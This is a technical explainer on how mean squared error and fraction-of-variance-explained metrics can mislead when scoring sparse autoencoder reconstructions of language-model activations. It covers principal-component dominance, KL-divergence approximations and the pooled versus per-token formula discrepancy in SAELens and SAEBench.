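# What mean squared error and fraction of variance explained miss in sparse autoencoder reconstruction

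## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network. It takes in a vector of numbers from inside the larger network and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers use these directions to study how the larger network computes its answers, because a direction more often responds to one recognisable thing than a single neuron does. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found directions for Arabic script and for DNA sequences in a one-layer language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained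 a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4.

The approximation is never exact. Researchers usually measure the squared error and report it either directly, as mean squared error, or as a fraction of the original vectors' variance, called the fraction of variance unexplained. The fraction of variance explained is one minus this fraction.

### The activation vector

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many SAE studies use, each vector has 768 coordinates. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the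 vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Most of the SAEs discussed here reconstruct its value for one token at one layer, which is called an activation vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each sublayer reads the stream through a normalization layer. In GPT-2, this layer takes a single token's vector, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, doubling every coordinate of the activation also doubles the divisor, so the sublayer's input doesn't change. The vector's length still has an indirect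 effect, because the sublayer adds its output to the raw stream, where that output is smaller relative to a longer vector. One very large coordinate also raises the divisor, which shrinks all the others in the sublayer's input. Plain squared error doesn't account for normalization, because researchers compute it on the raw stream.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ coordinates and $m$ for the number of dictionary directions, which is usually many times larger than $d$. The SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

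$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and passes the $m$ resulting numbers (the pre-activations) through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. What survives is the list of coefficients $f(x)$. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction, a column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds a constant vector, so that

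$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Some versions also subtract the constant vector from the activation before encoding it. Sparse autoencoders have more directions than coordinates because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and relying on only a few being present at once. The autoencoder also has to be sparse, because with enough directions active at once it could copy any vector without learning anything about it.

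SAE designs differ mainly in how they achieve that sparsity. The oldest combines ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the coefficients. The penalty drives weak coefficients to zero but also makes the remaining ones too small. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and discards the rest. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest across a batch of $n$ tokens during training and switches to a single fixed threshold afterwards. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues applied to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a separate threshold for each direction, leaves values above it unchanged, and is trained with a penalty on the number of active directions.

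The common measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active directions per token. For TopK it equals $k$ by construction. Under BatchTopK the number of active directions varies widely between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda counted one on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

The error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the SAE does not reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) study this vector in its own right in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" refers to the variance that SAEs fail to explain.

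### Squared error and the fraction of variance unexplained

Mean squared error is the squared length of the error vector, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Some code divides the mean squared error (MSE) by the number of coordinates, which changes it by a constant factor. MSE works well enough for comparing two SAEs on the same activations, but it is hard to interpret on its own because its size depends on the units. Multiplying every activation and reconstruction by ten makes the error a hundred times larger without changing the quality of the SAE. Activations from different layers and models differ in scale by large factors, so an MSE of 5 may be excellent for one layer or model and terrible for another.

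The standard remedy is to divide by what a trivial reconstruction would leave. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the dataset. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the ratio in an equivalent way, as the SAE's reconstruction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the dataset mean. A value of 0 is perfect reconstruction and a value of 1 is no better than that constant guess. Nothing stops the ratio from rising above 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, since an SAE can do worse than the constant guess.

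The formula sums the errors of all tokens before dividing, and it is called "pooled FVU" when it needs to be distinguished from other formulas. Some papers use "FVU" for other quantities. For example, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its squared size. The result also depends on which tokens are included. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text.

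Subtracting the mean in the denominator can change the fraction of variance explained a great deal. Activations at a given layer tend to share an offset, a vector present in roughly the same amount for every token. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, writes the total variance as the mean squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their mean. Suppose these two quantities are 100 and 90, so the variance is 10. An SAE that outputs the mean vector for every token, with no direction active, leaves an error of 10. It has explained 90 percent of the raw squared length but none of the variance. Zero is the right score because the decoder's constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ can supply the offset by itself, and the offset does not distinguish one token from another.

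### Principal components, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Activations can vary more in some directions than in others, and principal components describe how the variance is distributed. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as coordinates. The variances along all the components add up to the total variance, which is the denominator of the FVU (up to the factor $N$). An SAE's score therefore depends heavily on how well it reconstructs the activations along the components with the largest variances.

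Two further measures concern the model's predictions instead of its activations. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to reduce, is the average over tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 1.39 if the probability was one quarter. Text is never wholly predictable, so even the unmodified model has a loss well above zero. SAE studies therefore report how much the loss increases when they replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model.

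Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, without using the correct next token. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the altered model's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. An altered model may happen to predict some tokens better than the original, which offsets worse predictions on others in the cross-entropy, but every difference in predictions adds to the KL divergence.

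### Uses of the score

Squared error is first of all a training loss. TopK SAEs minimise it directly, usually with a small extra term to keep all directions in use, and the other designs minimise it together with a sparsity penalty. It is smooth and takes little compute, since researchers can calculate it at one layer without running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues also point out that training does not use the directions' effects on the model's output, so researchers can use those effects afterwards as an independent check that the directions matter to the model.

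The drawback is that the SAE has a limited number of active directions, and training uses them wherever they reduce squared error fastest, whether or not the model uses what they represent. Even zero error doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active direction per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by filling the space densely with directions, yet be of no interest. Bricken and colleagues looked for some time for a single metric that would serve the role test loss does in the rest of machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They instead combined reading the directions by hand, counting how often they fire, testing on toy problems with known answers, and measuring the reconstruction loss.

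Researchers also use the score to rank dictionaries. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, trained on every layer and sublayer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and analysts need some measure to choose among them. Comparing errors makes sense only at equal L0, since an SAE with more active directions has an easier task. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise during training pushed the L0 of some JumpReLU SAEs as low as 122, against a target of 256. FVE rose with L0 across all runs (a correlation of 0.75), so to isolate other effects, the comparison of reconstruction scores included only SAEs with an L0 between 240 and 320. Comparisons should also account for dictionary size, because a larger dictionary reaches a low error more easily.

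Even a fair comparison of squared error can rank SAEs differently from a comparison of how well the model performs with them. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at three levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. BatchTopK had the lower normalized error at all three levels, but it damaged the model's cross-entropy less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest, with 16 active directions. They tested one layer and one dictionary size and could match the sparsity of the JumpReLU SAEs only approximately, so the reversal may not matter much. Gao and colleagues found that, among their own dictionaries at a fixed L0, squared error and the loss of predictive quality fell together along a smooth curve as the dictionaries grew. Squared error therefore does track the model's performance, at least within one family of SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues nonetheless use the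 increase in cross-entropy as their main measure of fidelity and report the FVU in an appendix.

The most ambitious use of explained variance is to support a claim about understanding. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes an explained variance close to 1 to indicate that the sparse code "retains nearly all information present in the original dense embeddings". *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for an SAE on image activations and draws much the same conclusion. But variance measures size, so if 99 percent of it lies along one direction, a dictionary that reproduces only that direction will score 0.99, whatever the other directions encode. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) more carefully calls reconstruction quality a proxy that shows how faithfully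 an SAE reproduces activations but not whether its directions are useful.

The gap can be very large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. These SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but with PC1 set aside, they left 33.0 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Qwen is the most extreme of the models they examined, and their dictionaries are small, with only four directions for each coordinate of the activation, so a larger dictionary would presumably have left less. A larger dictionary is unlikely to remove the error entirely, though. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of SAEs of increasing size, the fit improved substantially once they included a part that does not shrink with size. Some variance will stay unexplained, and the question is when a small unexplained fraction is also a small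 loss, either to the model that computes from the reconstruction or to the analyst who studies the dictionary in place of the activation.

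## How squared error weights directions and tokens

The pooled fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a weighted average of the unexplained fractions of the separate directions in activation space, with each direction weighted by its share of the total variance. It is also a weighted average over tokens, with each token weighted by its squared distance from the mean activation. Neither set of weights depends on what the model does with the activation, so a small FVU doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction error has little effect on the model.

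### The split over directions

Take $d$ unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of an error vector $e_i = x_i - \hat{x}_i$ is the sum of its squared components along these vectors, and the same holds for $x_i - \bar{x}$. Each direction therefore has an FVU of its own and a share of the variance:

$$\text{FVU}_j = \frac{\sum_i (v_j \cdot e_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_j \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}))^2}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sum_i (v_j \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}))^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

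In the product $w_j\,\text{FVU}_j$ the direction's own variance cancels, which leaves its squared error divided by the total variance. Adding up the products gives

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_j w_j\, \text{FVU}_j .$$

The identity is exact for any set of perpendicular directions. Principal components are the most useful choice because they concentrate the variance in as few directions as possible, which makes the weights as unequal as they can be. As long as the SAE does no worse than the constant guess along a direction, that direction adds at most $w_j$ to the score.

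### The dominance factor

Now keep PC1 separate and pool all the other directions. Write $w$ for PC1's share of the variance. The sum has two terms, which is the form Delisle and Tan use:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 exactly, the first term vanishes, and the content FVU is the total FVU multiplied by $1/(1-w)$. This multiplier is the dominance factor. Here is an example with a total variance of 1,000:

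| | Variance | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 970 | 0 | 0% |
| All other directions | 30 | 4.2 | 14% |
| Total | 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.42% |

The SAE explains 99.58 percent of the total variance but fails to explain 14 percent of the variance outside one direction. The dominance factor is $1/0.03$, or about 33. These figures are close to what Delisle and Tan measured on GPT-2.

The factor is only as good as its condition, that PC1 is reconstructed almost exactly. To see how exact it has to be, let $s$ be the share of the total squared error that lies along PC1. The content error is then $1-s$ of the total error and the content variance is $1-w$ of the total variance, so without any approximation

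$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}} = \frac{1-s}{1-w} .$$

The simple factor is accurate only when PC1's error is small compared with the rest of the error, which is a stricter requirement than a small FVU along PC1. Suppose the SAE in the example left 0.1 percent of PC1's variance unexplained. That adds an error of 0.97, nearly a fifth of the new total of 5.17, and the ratio falls from 33 to 27. If the error were spread over directions in proportion to their variance, $s$ would equal $w$ and the total FVU would match the FVU in every direction. Delisle and Tan found that $s$ was below 0.3 percent in their SAEs, so the simple factor described them well.

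A dominant direction distorts the size of the score more than it distorts rankings. When two SAEs reconstruct the same activations and both get PC1 almost exactly right, their total FVUs are their content FVUs divided by the same number, so both measures rank them the same way. The rankings can differ only when there is some error along PC1. For example, an SAE with no error along PC1 and an error of 4.2 elsewhere has a lower total FVU than one with an error of 2 along PC1 and 3 elsewhere (0.42 against 0.5 percent), even though the second loses less of the content variance (10 against 14 percent). Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable, because $w$ changes. A content loss of 14 percent gives a total FVU of 0.42 percent where $w$ is 0.97, and 7 percent where $w$ is 0.5.

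### Deleting a small direction

Suppose one of the smaller directions in the example has a variance of 1, which is 0.1 percent of the total, and carries a yes/no property, with the component along it equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no, both equally common. Deleting this direction from the reconstruction gives every token the mean value, 0, along it. This raises the squared error by at most 1 and the FVU by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.42 to 0.52 percent. The increase is smaller if the SAE was already missing part of the direction. Someone who could always read the property correctly from this direction can then only guess.

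An increase from 4.2 to 5.2 is large enough to notice when comparing two similar dictionaries. But the score would rise just as much if the SAE became slightly worse along every direction, so the increase doesn't show that a whole property is missing from the reconstruction.

Squared error also gives little weight to rare properties. A component that takes two values a distance $\delta$ apart, one of them on a fraction $p$ of tokens, has variance $p(1-p)\delta^2$. This is $0.25\,\delta^2$ for a property present on half the tokens and about $0.01\,\delta^2$ for one present on 1 percent of tokens. Dropping the rare property therefore adds about 1/25 as much squared error, even though the two values are equally easy to tell apart on any given token.

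*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) compares this weighting with one based on linear prediction. If a reconstruction may use only a fixed number of directions, squared error penalizes each omitted direction in proportion to its variance, without limit. The alternative penalty measures how much the predictions of a regularized linear regression change when it is refitted to the reconstruction, and it levels off once a direction is easy to read. When all prediction tasks count equally, both penalties rank directions by variance, so the highest-variance directions should be kept under either one. The two rankings can differ when some tasks matter more than others. Deshpande also proves that reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can preserve different readouts.

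### The split over tokens

The same sum can run over tokens instead of directions:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i a_i\, r_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\lVert e_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the fraction of token $i$'s squared distance from the mean that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and $a_i$ is that token's weight. If 999 of 1,000 tokens lie at distance 1 from the mean and one lies at distance 100, the squared distances add up to 10,999, and the distant token contributes 10,000 of that, or 91 percent. An SAE that reconstructs that token perfectly and returns the mean for the other 999 has an FVU of 9 percent, which means it explains 91 percent of the variance.

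The split by token and the split by direction both sum the same table of squared components, which has a row for each token and a column for each direction. A single extreme token can therefore make one direction dominant. In the example, the direction from the mean to the distant token holds at least 91 percent of the variance, so PC1 is dominant as well. PC1 can also be dominant because activations vary widely along it on most tokens. The value of $w$ can be the same in both cases, but leaving out a few tokens changes the score a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

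Squared error gives a token ten times as far from the mean a hundred times the weight. The normalization layers suggest that the model is not more sensitive to errors on distant tokens, since each sublayer divides out most of an activation's length before using it. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output 219 times as much, measured in KL divergence, as swapping their lengths. Part of that ratio may only mean that ordinary tokens differ more in direction than in length, but this more direct evidence still gives little support to weighting tokens by squared distance.

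### From squared error to the change in the output

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's first large public set of SAEs, warns that FVU leaves out the causal effect of the error on the model's loss. For small errors there is a formula for that effect, and squared error is a special case of it.

Let $z$ be the vector of logits, as the model's scores for the next token are called, and $p$ the resulting probabilities. The probability of token $a$ satisfies $\log p_a = z_a - A(z)$, where $A(z) = \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If using the reconstruction changes the logits by $\Delta$, then the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions is

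$$\text{KL} = A(z + \Delta) - A(z) - \sum_a p_a \Delta_a .$$

The slope of $A$ with respect to $z_a$ is $p_a$, so the first-order part of $A(z+\Delta) - A(z)$ cancels the last term. What remains is the second-order part:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top S\, \Delta, \qquad S = \text{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

The matrix $S$ is the Fisher information of the output distribution, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the logits change. $\Delta^\top S \Delta$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and does no damage. A moderate change to the logits of tokens with almost no chance of coming next does almost no damage either.

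The remaining step goes from the logits back to the activation. To first order, an error $e$ changes the logits by $-Je$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Substituting gives

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top S J .$$

Several recent papers derive this formula for other purposes. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for steering, the practice of adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives it for small interventions generally. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that replacing the network by its Jacobian loses nothing at this order, because the term for the curvature of the layers in between is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence at zero error, which is zero. The formula describes the prediction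 at one position, but an error on one token can also change the predictions at later tokens, each with its own $F$, and errors on several tokens can interact.

The formula works well for small changes. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared its predictions with the measured KL divergence across 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted values was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

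Squared error equals $e^\top F e$ when $F$ is the identity matrix, and any positive multiple of the identity would rank SAEs the same way. In real models, $F$ is far from a multiple of the identity. Wang and colleagues computed $F$ exactly for GPT-2 small at four layers, and the best-fitting multiple of the identity missed it by at least 97 percent of its size. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ was in the tens of millions. Each eigenvalue is the model's sensitivity along one direction, so errors of equal length can have very different effects on the prediction.

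### When the rankings reverse

Two directions are enough to reverse a ranking. Let the sensitivity be 0.001 along $a$ and 0.1 along $b$, with no interaction between them.

| | Error along $a$ | Error along $b$ | Squared error | KL, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.0045 |
| Second SAE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The second SAE has one ninth of the squared error but does eleven times the damage. In a comparison of this kind, ranking by squared error and ranking by damage give opposite results whenever the ratio of the sensitivities (here 100) exceeds the ratio of the squared errors (here 9). If $a$ is a direction of large variance and $b$ one of small variance, squared error training favors the second SAE.

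The formula for damage doesn't include the denominator of the FVU. In the earlier example, the 0.42 percent and the 14 percent describe the same error vectors and therefore the same change in the output. Excluding PC1 shows the loss in the remaining directions, but whether that loss matters to the model depends on $F$.

Such a pair of SAEs is algebraically possible, but whether training produces one depends on where trained SAEs leave their error. If $F$ were the same for every token, the average damage would be half the sum, over its eigenvectors, of the sensitivity times the mean squared error along that eigenvector. Two SAEs that spread their error over these directions in the same proportions would then rank the same way on squared error and on KL divergence, however uneven the sensitivities were. This may be why Gao and colleagues found such a regular relation between the two when they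 changed only the size of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary may shrink the error without much changing how it is spread over directions. When they changed the type of SAE, their TopK SAEs improved on earlier designs by more in downstream loss than in squared error, which suggests that the error had moved to directions the model is less sensitive to.

At least for small errors, the KL divergence can't exceed half the largest sensitivity times the squared error, so a low enough squared error keeps the divergence small whatever the error's direction. In practice, the size of an error can also predict its effect fairly well. Picozzi removed single active SAE features from Pythia-410M in 303 trials. The formula with $F$ ranked the resulting KL divergences almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.997), but the strength of the feature's activation alone reached 0.896. Removing one feature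 is a simpler case than the error of a whole reconstruction, which mixes many directions.

### Large errors and changing sensitivity

The formula is local, and SAE errors are not always small. A content FVU of 14 percent corresponds to a typical error about 37 percent as long as the content part of the activation, because $\sqrt{0.14} \approx 0.37$. *GIF* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in language models, states that the expansion doesn't bound the approximation error at a fixed perturbation size or guarantee equal accuracy in all directions. Wang and colleagues prove that the quadratic term is reliable within a certain radius, but this radius shrinks with the smallest sensitivity involved. In their tests on synthetic models, their steps were longer than the radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183.

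The formula is inaccurate partly because of how logits are converted to probabilities, and it can overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and an error raises one logit by $\delta$ and lowers the other by $\delta$. The formula gives a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$, and the exact value is $\ln \cosh \delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$ both are 0.005, but at $\delta = 3$ the formula gives 4.5 and the true value is 2.3. Next, suppose one token has probability 0.001, another has the rest, and the error raises the unlikely token's logit by 10. The formula gives 0.05, but the true value is 3.1, because the error makes the unlikely token by far the most likely one, while the formula still weights it by its original probability.

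The layers in between complicate this further. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the residual stream of a trained model divides into regions where small changes barely affect the output, and that the boundaries between regions are sharper in larger and longer-trained models. $F$ is small inside such a region and doesn't measure how close the boundary is. However, part of this pattern comes from the KL divergence itself. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), KL divergence followed a step-like curve even when the researchers moved the activation in a straight line just before the unembedding, where no later layers could produce a step.

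*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a stronger result. It measures how far an early-layer activation must rotate towards one direction, another, or a mixture of the two before the downstream response passes a threshold. If any matrix described the response, these distances would trace an ellipse, which has an exponent of 2. Random directions and principal components gave about 2. Directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave about 2.3 across six models. SAE dictionary directions gave a smaller excess over 2 in the one model where they were tested. With an exponent above 2, an even mixture of two concepts has to go further than the ellipse predicts before the output changes. So a quadratic formula may still work for large errors that point in no particular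 direction, but it misjudges errors that line up with a concept. Sensitivity also varied less between directions than the eigenvalues of $F$ might suggest. In KL divergence, the most responsive direction tested was about 70 times as responsive as the least.

Finally, $F$ changes from token to token, because both the probabilities and the Jacobian depend on the activation. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the variance of a given change in their logits is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A small error that changes the logits equally therefore does about 25 times less damage when the model is 99 percent sure than when it is undecided, so an SAE whose errors fall mostly on confident predictions can do less harm than one with the same squared error elsewhere. An average $F$ would miss this, but computing $F$ for every token takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues calculate that assembling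 the Jacobian for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of derivative computations for each activation. Running the model on the reconstruction and measuring the KL divergence directly takes much less computation and doesn't assume that the error is small.

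## Different formulas reported as variance explained

Papers and software compute "variance explained" in at least five ways, and the same reconstructions can score above 99 percent with one formula and below 75 percent with another. All five divide squared error by a measure of the activations' size or spread. They differ in whether they subtract the mean and whether they divide before or after summing over tokens or coordinates. The pooled FVU sums over all tokens and coordinates and then divides once, so it splits exactly into weighted averages over directions and over tokens.

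### Averaging over tokens

The main rival to the pooled FVU computes the ratio for each token separately and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

In the notation of the split over tokens, this is the plain average of the $r_i$, so every token has weight $1/N$ instead of $a_i$. The two formulas can disagree enormously when a few tokens lie far from the mean. Take twenty tokens, two of which lie at opposite ends of the space, so that they don't shift the mean:

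| | Squared distance from the mean, each | Squared error, each | Unexplained fraction, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ordinary tokens | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 2 distant tokens | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The squared errors add up to 7.4 and the squared distances to 2,018, so the pooled FVU is 0.37 percent. The per-token average is $(18 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.001)/20$, or 27 percent. Variance explained could therefore be accurately reported as 99.6 percent or 73 percent for the same SAE on the same text. The lower figure is much closer to the 70 percent that the SAE explains on a typical token here.

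The gap between the formulas has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be token $i$'s squared distance from the mean, divided by the average squared distance. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{per-token}} + \text{Cov}(r_i, s_i).$$

The two scores agree if the unexplained fraction has no correlation with distance from the mean. If the SAE reconstructs distant tokens relatively better, as in the example, the covariance is negative and the pooled score is the higher of the two.

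The formulas can also rank two SAEs differently. Suppose a second SAE has a squared error of 0.25 on each ordinary token and 3 on each distant one. Its pooled FVU is worse than the first SAE's (0.52 against 0.37 percent), but its per-token average is better (22.5 against 27 percent).

Tokens very close to the mean can also distort the per-token average, because their denominators are tiny. If the example gains one token at a squared distance of 0.001 from the mean, with the same squared error of 0.3 as the ordinary tokens, that token's ratio is 300. The per-token average rises from 27 percent to more than 1,400 percent, while the pooled FVU rises only from 0.37 to 0.38 percent. Activations with hundreds of coordinates probably seldom lie that close to their mean, but a single one is enough to push the average variance explained far below zero.

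The per-token average also doesn't measure a fraction of variance. Both formulas give an FVU of exactly 1 to an SAE that returns the mean for every token. No other constant has a lower pooled FVU, because the mean minimizes total squared error, but another constant can have a lower per-token average. For example, if three one-dimensional activations are at −1 and one is at 3, the mean is 0. An SAE that returns −6/7 for every token then has a per-token-averaged FVU of 43 percent, so it counts as explaining 57 percent of the variance even though its output is the same for every token. Its pooled FVU is 124 percent, which correctly ranks it as worse than returning the mean. Training on plain squared error doesn't reward this, but it means that zero variance explained on the per-token scale isn't the best score a constant output can get.

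### Definition or bug

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, drew attention to the two formulas in *StefanHex's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He had gotten what he called nonsense results when he compared the pooled FVU from his own experiment with published scores that used the per-token average.

The published scores came from SAEBench, which used the same formula as SAELens, a widely used library for training and running SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents eight evaluations and lets readers compare more than 200 SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard suite, so its formula affects many comparisons.

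Heimersheim thought the pooled formula was the sensible one because its denominator is the variance of the data. He and a colleague, Lucius Bushnaq, couldn't think of a natural quantity that the per-token version corresponds to. He said the per-token version gives more weight to samples near the mean, which is accurate for the squared errors because each one is divided by its token's squared distance from the mean. He also mentioned a version that computes the FVU for each coordinate and then averages the results.

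In the replies, one commenter said they would be "very surprised" if the per-token formula were not a bug, because it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be very close to zero. They pointed to a line of SAELens code that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, which would be the pooled formula. Another commenter couldn't see where in the code the per-token formula came from.

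The confusion was understandable because the code did sum squares before dividing. But it summed over the coordinates of each vector, which gave one ratio per token, and a later line averaged the ratios. Heimersheim quoted that line in his answer, and the first commenter conceded the point but still called the pooled formula more principled. Heimersheim had the impression that people treated the two formulas as alternative definitions to choose between. He was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both.

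SAELens now reports the pooled figure as explained variance in its training log and keeps the per-token average under a name marked "legacy". Scores from older and newer versions are therefore on different scales, even if they have the same label.

For crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, Heimersheim recommended computing a separate FVU for each layer and averaging them only if they are similar. Heimersheim advised against joining the layers' vectors end to end and computing a single FVU, because the layers may have very different norms and variances. A single FVU would weight each layer by its variance, just as the pooled FVU weights directions.

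### Why the two scores can be proportional

Heimersheim plotted one formula against the other for several SAEs and found the scores roughly proportional within each of the two layers he examined, 3 and 4, though the ratio differed between them. He concluded that the choice of formula makes little difference when comparing SAEs, as long as it is consistent. He explained that changing the denominator only reweights the samples. Apart from noise and an overall scale, this has no effect unless SAEs do systematically better or worse on samples near the mean.

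The algebra makes this more precise, because "better or worse" can refer to the error itself or to the error as a fraction of the token's distance. If the unexplained fraction $r_i$ is unrelated to distance, the covariance above is zero and the two scores are equal. If instead the squared error $\lVert e_i \rVert^2$ is unrelated to distance, the average of the ratios factors into two averages, and

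$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{per-token}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} = \text{mean}\left(\lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2\right) \times \text{mean}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every SAE at a layer and usually differs between layers, which is the pattern he found. It is never less than 1, and it grows as the distances become more unequal. In the twenty-token example it is 91. The actual ratio is lower, at 74, because the SAE makes somewhat larger errors on the distant tokens.

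Proportionality of this kind preserves rankings within a layer, but comparisons between layers, between models, or between an SAE and a baseline scored with the other formula can still be misleading. The proportionality depends on the SAEs having similar patterns of error. The two SAEs that swapped ranks in the earlier example differ in how well they reconstruct distant tokens, and training methods that treat such tokens differently could cause the same reversal. Heimersheim's plot covers two layers and one collection of SAEs, so it is weak evidence about models with more extreme tokens.

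### Averaging over coordinates

A third approach computes an ordinary $R^2$, the standard measure of fit in regression, for each coordinate of the activation and then averages over the $d$ coordinates. This is the default for vector-valued predictions in the `r2_score` function of the Python library scikit-learn. In the split over directions, it replaces each coordinate's variance share $w_j$ with $1/d$, so a coordinate with very large variance has no more influence than any other. The same function can weight coordinates by their variance, which gives the pooled result.

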